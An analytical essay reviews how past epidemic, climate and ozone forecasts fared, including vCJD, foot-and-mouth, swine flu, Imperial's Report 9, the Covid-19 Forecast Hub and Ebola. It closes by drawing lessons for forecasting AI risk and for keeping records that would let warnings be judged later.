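By the 1990s it was clear that people could catch variant CJD, a fatal brain disease, from cattle with BSE. Ioannidis and colleagues report that modellers expected between 50 and 150,000 deaths in the UK. That range comes from a 2002 Nature paper by Neil Ferguson, Azra Ghani and colleagues. The upper figure applied only to the worst scenario they examined, in which BSE had also infected sheep. For infection from cattle alone, their 95% interval was 50 to 50,000 future deaths.

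Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of variant CJD, about 100 of them before the paper appeared, so the outcome was within the forecast range, near the bottom. Anyone who says that scientists predicted 150,000 deaths is quoting the top of the range for the worst scenario. Ioannidis and colleagues are fairer, because they also give the lower figure and note that it was close to the eventual toll, but they still count the episode as a failure.

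A better complaint is that the range was too wide to be much use. It was wide because nobody knew how long the disease takes to develop. Suppose 100 people have died ten years after eating infected meat. If the disease usually takes ten years, about half the victims have died and another 100 will follow. If it usually takes 30 years, the 100 may be only the first 1%, with 9,900 still to come. The same death count fits both cases, and only waiting could show which was right. A narrower range would have been more useful, but it would have overstated what anyone knew in 2002.

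The forecast also influenced policy less than people suppose. Britain had banned the riskiest parts of cattle from food in 1989, long before the forecast was made. The paper's policy advice was about sheep, for which the modellers thought further restrictions could remove up to 90% of any risk.

### The foot-and-mouth cull

When foot-and-mouth disease broke out on British farms in 2001, vets began by slaughtering the animals on infected farms. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* (Olofsson, 2025) describes how a team of modellers persuaded Tony Blair's government that the vets were not in control of the outbreak. The modellers calculated that the disease was spreading much faster than the vets believed, and forecast a far worse epidemic. The government overrode its senior vet and ordered the slaughter of all animals on every farm next to an infected one. *The 2009 Influenza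 Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of Britain's response to swine flu, describes this as the first time modelling had been used to influence policy during an epidemic.

The whole policy led to the slaughter of up to 10 million animals, on infected farms and neighbouring ones. Critics of the modellers usually cite this number, but it was never a forecast. The modellers forecast how the epidemic would develop without the wider cull, and that forecast can't be scored because the cull went ahead.

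Olofsson reports that critics complained of improbable biological assumptions and inaccurate data on animal populations in the models, and one critique called the affair a "salutary warning" about the abuse of models. New outbreaks peaked in late March, around when the cull of neighbouring farms began, so that cull is very unlikely to have caused the decline. It may still have shortened the months of scattered outbreaks that followed.

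The sociologist John Law thought the cull "unnecessarily and inappropriately draconian". *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022) reports that he blamed the model's opacity, which made the policy hard to contest. This criticism seems the most likely to apply to other forecasts. The vets knew how the disease behaved on farms, but they could not easily challenge a calculation they could not inspect. There is a fairly strong case that the wider cull was unnecessary, but a weaker one that the modellers overestimated the epidemic, because the cull went ahead and nobody saw what would have happened without it.

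### Where the 65,000 came from

In 2009 a new flu virus spread from Mexico and the United States. Britain had prepared for something much worse. People cite four very different figures for UK deaths.

| UK deaths | What the figure was |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | The highest planning figure from before the pandemic |
| 65,000 | The "reasonable worst case" that the government gave planners on 16 July 2009 |
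| 3,100 | The bottom of the range reported at the time |
| 457 | Known deaths by 18 March 2010 |

The figure of 750,000 deaths came from assuming that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die. A planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) calls it "relatively unlikely" that both rates would be so high, and explains that the scenario leaves out any government response. The 750,000 is therefore a projection from pessimistic assumptions. The figure of 65,000 deaths was also meant for planning. Hine found that England's chief medical officer took great care to tell journalists that it was not a prediction, but the impression spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths.

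Critics who compare 65,000 with 457 are treating the top of a range as the forecast, but even the bottom of the range was nearly seven times the actual figure. The government was partly to blame for the confusion, because most people would take a "reasonable" worst case to be reasonably likely. Hine's interviewees agreed that the term was unhelpful, and some pointed out that if planners choose the most pessimistic value for everything, the combined outcome becomes extremely unlikely. For instance, if three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being that bad, the chance that all three will be is one in a thousand.

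The range was too high because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. If 10 people die and doctors know of 1,000 cases, the death rate looks like 1%, but the actual rate is 0.1% if another 9,000 people had infections too mild to take them to a doctor. Many infections in 2009 were that mild, and much of the population already had some immunity. Blood surveys could have revealed this, but Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* points out that the results were not available until September, after the first wave.

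Once the modellers had enough data, they forecast the second wave well. Hine judged these forecasts "extremely accurate", but the government never used them publicly. Instead, the public heard the worst case, which officials revised sharply downwards in the autumn.

The 65,000 figure is also blamed for spending that it cannot have caused. Dealing with the outbreak cost £1.2 billion, according to The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response*. But the government had announced a larger stockpile of antiviral drugs in April and agreements for up to 90 million doses of vaccine in May, two months before the figure came out. One documented use of the figure was to check whether each region could cope with the bodies if that many people died.

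Hine thought the overall response was proportionate, but she heard that officials had struggled to switch from a plan built for a deadlier virus and may have continued testing and contact tracing for longer than was useful. She advised ministers to choose deliberately between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome while watching for signs of something worse.

### The Covid-19 Forecast Hub

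Famous cases are a poor sample of epidemic forecasts, because people remember the ones that went badly wrong. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides a much better sample, because it collected forecasts every week before the outcomes were known. The CDC and a university laboratory set it up in April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

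Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Teams gave ranges as well as single numbers, and the score penalises ranges that are wide or that miss the outcome. The baseline forecast was that next week's deaths would equal this week's, with a margin based on past changes. The Hub also combined each week's forecasts into a single forecast, the ensemble. The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and four other models.

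| Model | Error compared with the baseline | How often the 95% range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory, and it ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its predictions. It was the best model less often than any other, but its consistency is useful to a health department, which cannot know which model will be best next month. Nine models did no better than assuming no change.

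Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they went, with about 76% more error at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that distance was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. Most of the increase in error came from failing to allow for the possibility that deaths would rise. Over the first month, the models still became more useful relative to the no-change baseline, because the baseline's error grew even faster.

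Models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising, which was when a warning would have helped most, and too many when deaths were falling. A critic who looks only at forecasts made near a peak will therefore find mostly overestimates.

Forecasts of cases were less accurate than forecasts of deaths, probably because deaths follow cases by several weeks, which gives modellers some warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the forecasts' 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of case models did no better than assuming cases would stay the same, and a third did no better than extending a straight line. It found no consistent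 advantage for ensembles, which conflicts with the other two evaluations. It scored models on the percentage error in case numbers, though, which doesn't measure how accurately a team stated its uncertainty.

The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams made assumptions about both. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. Such assumptions hardly matter over a week or two, but over several months much of the forecaster's task is to predict what governments and frightened people will do.

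### Experts against the public

Journalists mostly asked experts for quick opinions rather than forecasts from models. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) tested such opinions in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public four questions about the rest of the year. Participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

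| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections in 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

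Experts were more accurate than the public on every question, and they remained so when the researchers compared them only with the most numerate quarter of the public. But the experts were also badly overconfident, and although their profession has a reputation for false alarms, they put deaths at less than half the true number.

The public's estimate of deaths was nearly as accurate as the experts', but only because two large errors partly cancelled out. People thought the virus was several times deadlier than it was, and they thought very few people would catch it. Anyone who scored only the death estimates would have concluded that expertise added little.

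The experts volunteered through social media, and probably few of them were advising the government, so the results are better evidence about the experts whom journalists quote than about official modelling. A good ensemble of models sometimes forecasts better than even the best-informed people. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier comparisons, in which people tended to beat models at forecasting cases. But in the two that covered Covid-19, the combined models were better at forecasting deaths.

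### Omicron without a lockdown

Most projections of what Covid-19 would do without restrictions are hard to check, because restrictions followed. A projection for England in December 2021 is easier to check. The Omicron variant was spreading fast, and the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies advised that without stricter measures hospital admissions would peak at 3,000 a day or more. Ministers kept existing rules, including masks and working from home, but ordered no lockdown, and admissions stayed below 3,000 a day.

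In several of the scenarios behind the advice, the modellers assumed that Omicron would make people as ill as the Delta variant had. It was considerably milder, as doctors in South Africa were already reporting. The modellers varied how well the virus evaded vaccines and how well boosters worked, but a wide range of scenarios is little protection if they all share a wrong assumption. Some of the gap between projected and actual admissions may still reflect caution rather than error, because many people cancelled their plans before Christmas and the booster campaign sped up, and both would have reduced admissions.

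American forecasters were struggling to predict the same variant's case numbers at the time. How fast a new threat spreads is a separate question from how much it harms each person, just as what an AI system can do is a separate question from how much harm it causes.

### Did epidemic forecasting fail?

Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research at Stanford University, and his co-authors criticized Covid-19 forecasting in June 2020. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) introduced their criticism as one side of a debate. Ioannidis and his colleagues blamed poor early data, models that assumed everyone mixes equally, undisclosed methods, groupthink, and the greater publicity given to extreme forecasts. They also objected that most models counted only Covid-19 deaths, even though restrictions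 did harm too. For instance, people with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals, and cancer treatment was delayed.

Some of their examples are damning. One model put total US deaths at 350,000 by the end of June 2020 if states reopened, and about 122,700 people had died by then. New York expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 Covid-19 patients in hospital. (New York had locked down by then, which complicates the comparison.)

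Other examples from Ioannidis and colleagues are weaker. They write that a Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, against 896 that occurred. According to the announcement they quote, lifting restrictions "gradually over the next month" could result in that many deaths. The month refers to the reopening, and no date is given for the deaths in that sentence. They also list as a failure the warning by Ashish Jha, a Harvard health researcher, that the US would pass 200,000 deaths sometime in September. Daily deaths fell below the rate Jha assumed but then rose again, as Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledged in the August version, and the country passed 200,000 in September.

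In March 2020 Ioannidis wrote an article that mentioned 10,000 American deaths as one extreme possibility and tens of millions as the other. Critics accused him of predicting 10,000. He objected, reasonably, that his point had been that nobody knew. They had treated the bottom of his range as a forecast, just as others had treated the top of the range for swine flu.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, published the reply. They agree that the forecasts were bad, but think it was a mistake to ask for a single number in the first place, and a mistake to judge the danger by whether that number came true. Their argument starts from the sizes of 72 past epidemics. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^(−α), and they estimate that α is below 1 for pandemic deaths. Suppose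 it is 0.5. Pandemics that kill 100 times as many people are then only 10 times as rare, so the larger ones contribute 10 times as much to the average toll. The average depends almost entirely on the rarest and worst events, and a record of ordinary outbreaks says very little about it. (Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but that does not make it any easier to estimate from the record.)

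When infections grow exponentially, uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected harm. If 100 infections grow at a continuous rate *r* per day, there will be 100 × e^(60*r*) after 60 days. A rate of 10% gives about 40,000 infections, 8% gives 12,000 and 12% gives 134,000. If 8% and 12% are equally likely, the expected number is 73,000, nearly twice the figure for 10%. A forecaster who uses only the best guess of the rate will therefore be too low on average.

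Ioannidis and colleagues answer that the 72 epidemics are a biased sample, because the worst epidemics were recorded while thousands of outbreaks that killed more than 1,000 people may have gone unnoticed. Taleb and colleagues reply that they were studying extremes on purpose, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics give similar values of α. Subsets of a biased list share its bias, so this does not fully answer the objection. But the two sides are partly discussing different quantities. Including thousands of forgotten small outbreaks would hardly change α, which describes how quickly the probability falls with size among the largest epidemics. It would greatly lower the estimated chance that any particular new outbreak becomes one of the largest, which is the estimate a minister wants in the first week of an outbreak.

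The two sides disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. Both favour cheap early measures such as masks and avoiding large gatherings. Ioannidis accepted that a short lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths were possible, and Taleb and colleagues regard lockdowns as the consequence of failing to act earlier. Their disagreement is about how long to keep assuming the worst. Ioannidis and colleagues want to abandon extreme projections once solid data contradict them. They ask whether governments should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.000000000001% chance, and how much other harm the preparation would cause. Taleb and colleagues think that for contagious threats, the burden of proof is on whoever claims there is no danger.

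The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), partly agreed with Taleb, writing that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". The Hub's later results are more favorable to forecasters than either side was. Its ensemble's ranges were nearly calibrated overall, up to four weeks ahead. Nobody has shown similar calibration for forecasts of a whole pandemic's size.

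### How much carries over to AI

The ensemble earned its reputation by forecasting a few weeks ahead, in an epidemic where every state reported new death counts each week. The closest equivalents for AI are test scores, revenue and reported incidents, and a similar hub for forecasting those would be useful. It would be little help with extinction, because a forecast of no change would be right every time until an extinction happened. Combining forecasts may still help, but mainly when the forecasters make different mistakes. The Covid-19 models tended to miss rises at the same time, and averaging the forecasts of experts who share a wrong assumption about AI won't remove the resulting error.

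Epidemiologists also did well at estimating how large the outbreak already was. In January 2020, modellers at Imperial College London used three cases outside China to estimate that the country had between 190 and more than 4,000, and they kept raising the estimate over the following days, as Engelmann and colleagues recount. Later that month, a Hong Kong team concluded that Wuhan had tens of thousands of cases when officials had reported a couple of thousand, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic*. This method could transfer to AI if someone measures what share of incidents goes undetected. If a company stages 50 incidents and its monitors catch 10, or a fifth, then 20 real detections suggest about 100 real incidents. The estimate would cover only the kinds of incident that the company thought to stage.

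Early estimates of severity deserve more suspicion. In the 2009 flu pandemic they were too high because the mildest cases went uncounted. Reports of AI systems escaping control have the same weakness if they omit how many times such systems ran without incident. Forecasts can also be too low because they assume that people will follow the rules. Quanta Magazine describes a model that the University of Illinois used to plan its reopening in autumn 2020, with tests for every student twice a week. Within a week of the start of term, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving, partly because some who knew they were infected went to parties. An AI safety plan that relies on every company and user obeying it could underestimate risk for the same reason.

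The experts' advantage over the public is harder to extend to AI forecasts. Epidemiologists in April 2020 had never seen this virus, but they knew how earlier ones had spread and roughly how many infected people usually die. AI researchers know a great deal about AI systems but have no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from. If specialists who could draw on centuries of outbreaks set ranges that were much too narrow, AI experts' ranges should probably be even wider.

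Epidemics also give forecasters time to correct themselves. The British government replaced its worst-case estimate for swine flu after seven weeks, and each year without a surge in variant CJD ruled out some of the larger projected epidemics. Harms from AI that build up gradually, such as fraud or cyberattacks, would allow the same correction. A sudden loss of control over AI might not, so the record of epidemic forecasting gives little reason either to trust or to dismiss forecasts of that danger.

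## Judging a warning that people acted on

Suppose engineers warn a town that its river will flood. The town builds a wall, and the streets stay dry. The dry streets could mean that the warning was wrong or that the wall worked. The same problem made the 2001 forecast of foot-and-mouth disease impossible to score, and it will arise again if governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows.

The town can still learn a good deal about the warning in four ways:

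1. *Rerun the model with what actually happened.* The engineers enter the rain that fell and the wall that the town built. If the model gives the river level that people measured, they can take the wall out and see what it gives then.
2. *Compare places that acted differently.* A similar town downstream may have built no wall.
3. *Check intermediate predictions.* The engineers also predicted how high the river would rise upstream, where no wall could affect it.
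4. *Test the assumptions separately.* If the model assumes that the soil absorbs a tenth of the rain, someone can measure that.

### The 510,000 deaths

The best-known case is *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), a set of projections that Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown. *Report 9* simulated how Covid-19 would spread between individuals at home, school, work and elsewhere. In the main scenario, each infected person initially infects 2.4 others (the reproduction number), and 0.9% of infected people die.

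| What people do | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: no measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: for about three months, ill people isolate, their households quarantine and over-70s avoid contact | About 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Suppression: isolation and quarantine, with distancing for everyone and school closures switched on and off over two years | 8,700 to 39,000 | Not given |

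You can estimate the top figure without an elaborate simulation. In the model, 81% of people catch the virus, and 65 million × 81% × 0.9% is about 474,000.

Ferguson and colleagues called the top row's condition "unlikely" and expected people to change their behaviour even without orders, so the top figure is a projection. Green (2023), in *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, nevertheless counts it as a failed prediction and objects that none of the death figures came true. The UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). That is less than half the top figure, close to the middle one and six times the highest in the bottom row. These comparisons are not fair tests, because Britain followed none of the three policies, and vaccines and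 new variants arrived along the way. Anyone who praises the 250,000 figure as almost exactly right is therefore making the same mistake as Green.

The argument for suppression depended more on the model's mitigation scenario than on its projection of 510,000 deaths. Even with mitigation, the model projected that patients would need eight times as many intensive care beds as Britain and America could provide.

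### Running the model again

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran Imperial's model with a public version of its code, because Imperial had not released the original. They set the model to produce about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, simulated all the suppression measures starting in late March, and compared the results with recorded deaths. The model tracked the first wave well when the reproduction number was between about 3 and 3.5. Ferguson's team had tried only values from 2.0 to 2.6, which were too optimistic.

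The match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Rice and colleagues chose the reproduction number after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that changing other inputs could also have produced a fit. Their best fit implied that about 10% of people had been infected in the first wave. Antibody surveys found about 5%, though they may have missed some infections. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson defended the original inputs on different grounds. He estimated that the epidemic had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which was within the range his team had explored.

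The result also depends on other inputs. The public version of the program has 940, many of them unused for Covid-19. With a reproduction number of 2.4 and measures that start early, the original result was 8,700 deaths. When 19 influential inputs are varied within plausible ranges, the average is nearly twice the original result, and a few runs give five or six times as many deaths. Two of the most influential inputs are how much distancing reduces contact and how soon ill people isolate. Even this wider range falls well short of the deaths that occurred. Ministers who saw only the single figure could not have known how much it could change with these inputs.

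Chance also limits what we can learn from a rerun. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, simulated the British epidemic up to 16 March 2020, using information largely available at the time. They found that more than four times as many people could have died by that date because of luck in who infects whom. A model that matches what happened may still give the wrong range of possible outcomes, because we observe only one of them.

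The intermediate predictions were fairly accurate. In the model, demand for intensive care peaked about three weeks after suppression began, and the number of Covid-19 patients in British hospitals peaked around 12 April, 20 days after the lockdown was announced. Ferguson and colleagues also expected infections to rebound once restrictions eased, as they did that autumn. These results help test the model's assumptions about how the disease progresses and spreads, but they don't show what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

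The assumed death rate can be checked separately. In the survey of British experts described earlier, the eventual figure for 2020 was 11.8 deaths per 1,000 infections. Imperial had assumed 9. Using the higher rate in the top row raises the 510,000 deaths to about 670,000. This adjustment is rough, because the actual rate depended on who caught the virus, and many of those infected were in care homes. So the biological assumptions were, if anything, too mild.

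The verdict on a measure can depend heavily on when someone judges it. In the model, mitigation reduced total deaths by 49%, but adding school and university closures cut the reduction to about 30%, or roughly 100,000 more deaths. Rice and colleagues explain that the closures held back the first wave and left more people to be infected after they ended, including older people who had stopped distancing. The closures would have looked like a success in June but might have looked like a disaster a year later. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later simulation of 74 countries, estimated effects on deaths ranging from a 73% reduction in Thailand to a 7% increase in the UK.

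### Would people have stayed at home anyway?

The main objection to the projections is that frightened people change their behaviour without being told to. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, complains that modellers treat behaviour as a fixed response to each measure, although people comply, resist, learn and grow tired. Conversable Economist's *Revisiting March 2020* replies that the 510,000 figure was an openly stated worst case, and that critics would have known this if they had read past the headlines.

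That reply works for the top row of the table but not the middle one. The estimate of 250,000 deaths accounts for specific changes, such as 70% of people with symptoms isolating, but assumes that most people under 70 otherwise carry on much as before. If those people would have kept their distance anyway, fewer people would have died under mitigation than the model showed, and the case for compulsion would have been weaker.

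*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of how much people did by choice. In England, confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day until 20 to 23 March, then by 6% a day until early April, and then shrank by 4% a day. Arnold and colleagues attribute the first change to the voluntary distancing that the government recommended from 17 March, and the second to the lockdown. If they are right, voluntary measures accounted for more than half of the slowdown and lengthened the doubling time from under four days to 12. Those measures were still not enough, because cases growing by 6% a day increase almost sixfold in a month.

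However, people might have become more careful as deaths rose, and the delay between infection and testing makes it hard to say which measure caused which change. Even the voluntary distancing was prompted, since the government's advice came on the day of Imperial's warning, and the warning itself frightened many people.

Comparisons between countries give different answers depending on which countries are chosen. Sweden closed far less by law than Britain did. At the death rate Imperial projected for an uncontrolled epidemic, about 80,000 Swedes would have died, but fewer than 10,000 died of Covid-19 in 2020. This is good evidence that nobody should have expected the uncontrolled scenario to happen. But Norway, which imposed a lockdown early, had about a tenth of Sweden's death rate that year.

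An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and research that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. Governments often locked down because their outbreaks were bad, so these comparisons make lockdowns look less effective than they were. The comparisons also measure the added effect of a legal order when many people are already staying at home, so distancing could have saved a great many lives even if the law caused only a small part of it.

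The projections were therefore a sound warning about what the virus could do, but they are much weaker evidence that only compulsory measures could have stopped it.

### The inquiry's 23,000

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted the warning but criticised the delay in acting on it. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* rejects the criticism that the March lockdown was wrong, but finds that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary. It adds that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a figure from Ferguson's team.

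Arnold and colleagues estimated that if both the voluntary measures and the lockdown had started a week earlier, there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, because cases would have been 74% lower. Their result follows almost entirely from the early growth rate. At 21% a day, cases multiply by 1.21⁷, or 3.8, in a week, so acting a week sooner leaves 1/3.8 of the cases, a reduction of 74%. The calculation assumes that people would have responded just as strongly a week earlier, when fewer had died and the news was less alarming. If they had responded less, the benefit would have been smaller.

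The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the figure of 23,000 lives that could have been saved. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, and the inquiry accepted in its reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the word was too definitive. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, points out the irony that the inquiry had criticised ministers for confusing forecasts with scenarios. The inquiry kept the figure, and the regulator did not dispute the inquiry's conclusions about timing.

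On the day the report appeared, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told Parliament that it had also found that the government's advice lacked proper economic and social modelling (Starmer 2025). Imperial had said that it did not consider the economic or ethical consequences, so even accurate projections would not have been enough to decide whether a lockdown would do more good than harm.

### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

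In September 2014 the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody stepped up the response or changed their behaviour. That figure included unreported cases, on the assumption that there were 2.5 true cases for each one reported. The projection for reported cases alone was 550,000, about 29 times the roughly 19,000 that the two countries had reported by that date.

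The CDC published a second scenario alongside it, in which the epidemic would be almost over by the same date if 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated and the dead were buried safely. A reader who saw only the 1.4 million figure missed the part that showed the outbreak could be stopped.

The CDC expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, and there were about 6,000. This intermediate projection was a third too high even though most of the new foreign help had not yet arrived.

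The CDC thought cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 143 days from the end of August to 20 January, a 15-day doubling time multiplies cases about 740-fold, and a 20-day doubling time about 140-fold. So the CDC's range allowed a fivefold difference in the number of cases, even if nobody changed anything.

The epidemic's decline does not show that every measure taken in response worked. Nine of the 11 treatment units that American troops built in Liberia never treated an Ebola patient, because cases had fallen before they opened. Safe burials, isolation organised by local communities and the units already working are more likely explanations for the decline. The warning may have helped by raising money and urgency, but President Obama had announced the deployment a week before the CDC published its projection. The threat was real, but the figure of 1.4 million cases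 was a poor guide to how many to expect and is best treated as an illustration of exponential growth.

### Separating emissions from physics

Climate projections are easier to judge because they combine an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond, and the two can be checked separately. A projection can get the temperature wrong because people emitted less than expected, and that error is not evidence against the physics.

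The correction divides warming by the rise in *forcing*, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projects 0.30°C of warming over a decade in which forcing rises by 0.6 watts, a response of 0.5°C per watt. If the world warms by only 0.20°C, the projection looks 50% too high. But if forcing rose by only 0.4 watts, the real response was also 0.5°C per watt, and the model's physics was right.

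In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues applied this test to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and the correction for forcing raised that to 14. The best-known miss was the middle scenario that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988, which overestimated warming by about half. Most of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans.

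This is a stronger vindication than the rerun of the Covid-19 model, because Hausfather and colleagues did not adjust the models to fit. They used estimates of actual forcing that other scientists had made for other purposes. The result covers only average global temperature, and does not show that projections of droughts, crop failures or economic damage were equally good.

### The ozone hole that nobody foresaw

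CFCs fell short of Hansen's assumptions partly because governments had acted on a different warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences then made several estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued.

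| Year of the estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7% (range 2% to 20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates changed because laboratories kept revising the speeds of the chemical reactions. By 1984 a legislator could reasonably have concluded that the scare was fading. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted the drop, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. Those reactions make chlorine far more destructive to ozone.

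But the underlying theory was right. In 1987 scientists flew research aircraft into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell where a reactive form of chlorine rose sharply. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Later amendments phased them out almost completely, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

Scientists have since used models with the corrected chemistry to estimate what the treaty prevented. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065. These figures depend on the assumed growth, and companies might have cut emissions without a treaty. But the chemistry behind the figures has passed tests that did not depend on the treaty.

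Dismissing the whole danger because the official estimate swung would have been a mistake, and swings in estimates of AI risk don't refute those estimates either. But chemists could measure each reaction in a laboratory and say what measurements from an aircraft should show if they were right. Forecasters of a loss of control over AI have few such measurements to offer so far.

### Forecasts that help to bring about what they describe

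Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. A *self-defeating* forecast prompts people to prevent the event, while a *self-fulfilling* one makes it more likely, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

Suppose a risk is 20% if nobody publishes a warning, and each percentage point in a published estimate prompts precautions that lower the risk by one point. A forecaster who publishes 20% eliminates the risk and looks like an alarmist, while one who publishes 0% leaves it at 20%. Only an estimate of 10% is still correct after publication, because it lowers the risk to 10%. But a legislator needs to know the risk if nobody acts, which is 20%.

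Suppose the risk starts at 5%, and every two percentage points in the published estimate add one point to the risk, because the warning persuades rivals to hurry. If a forecaster publishes an estimate of 10%, the risk rises to 10%, so the estimate is accurate even though publishing it caused half of the risk.

Warnings about AI's power may be leading governments to invest more in it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, a report on a conference held in Vienna in November 2026, describes the fear that such warnings convince governments that AI would bring an overwhelming strategic advantage. The same article credits warnings about acid rain and ozone with prompting international action, and suggests that a warning helps when it comes with a credible way to prevent the harm.

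Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that scenarios such as *AI 2027* record what AI companies intend to build, because they draw on conversations with engineers and on speeches by executives and investors. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts". When such a scenario comes true, this shows that companies with enormous budgets can carry out their plans.

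This is a good reason to give forecasters somewhat less credit than they claim for predicting AI's abilities. Their predictions can still be useful, because a published plan backed by enormous sums is good evidence of what will happen. But plans sometimes slip, and progress has run at about 75% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

Recht is less convincing about the harm. He writes that technologists want a machine god that will either kill people or keep them as pets, but *AI 2027* presents a takeover as a failure, and Amodei wants to slow development to avoid one. A company's plans can show which systems it will build, but someone still has to forecast the side effects. The makers of CFCs, for example, planned how much to produce, but did not intend to create the ozone hole. If Recht is right about the plans, the case for restrictions becomes somewhat stronger, because people can change a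 plan.

### Records to keep now

If governments restrict AI and nothing terrible happens, people will argue about whether the warnings were wrong. Whether anyone can settle the argument depends largely on what researchers, companies and governments write down beforehand.

- *The forecast and its conditions.* Forecasters should record the event, the date and two probabilities, one with the proposed restriction and one without it. They should also state which findings would lower their estimate.
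- *The model.* Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*, published files that allow anyone to reproduce the tables of March 2020, and an independent check confirmed that they work. AI forecasters should archive their code and assumptions on the day they publish.
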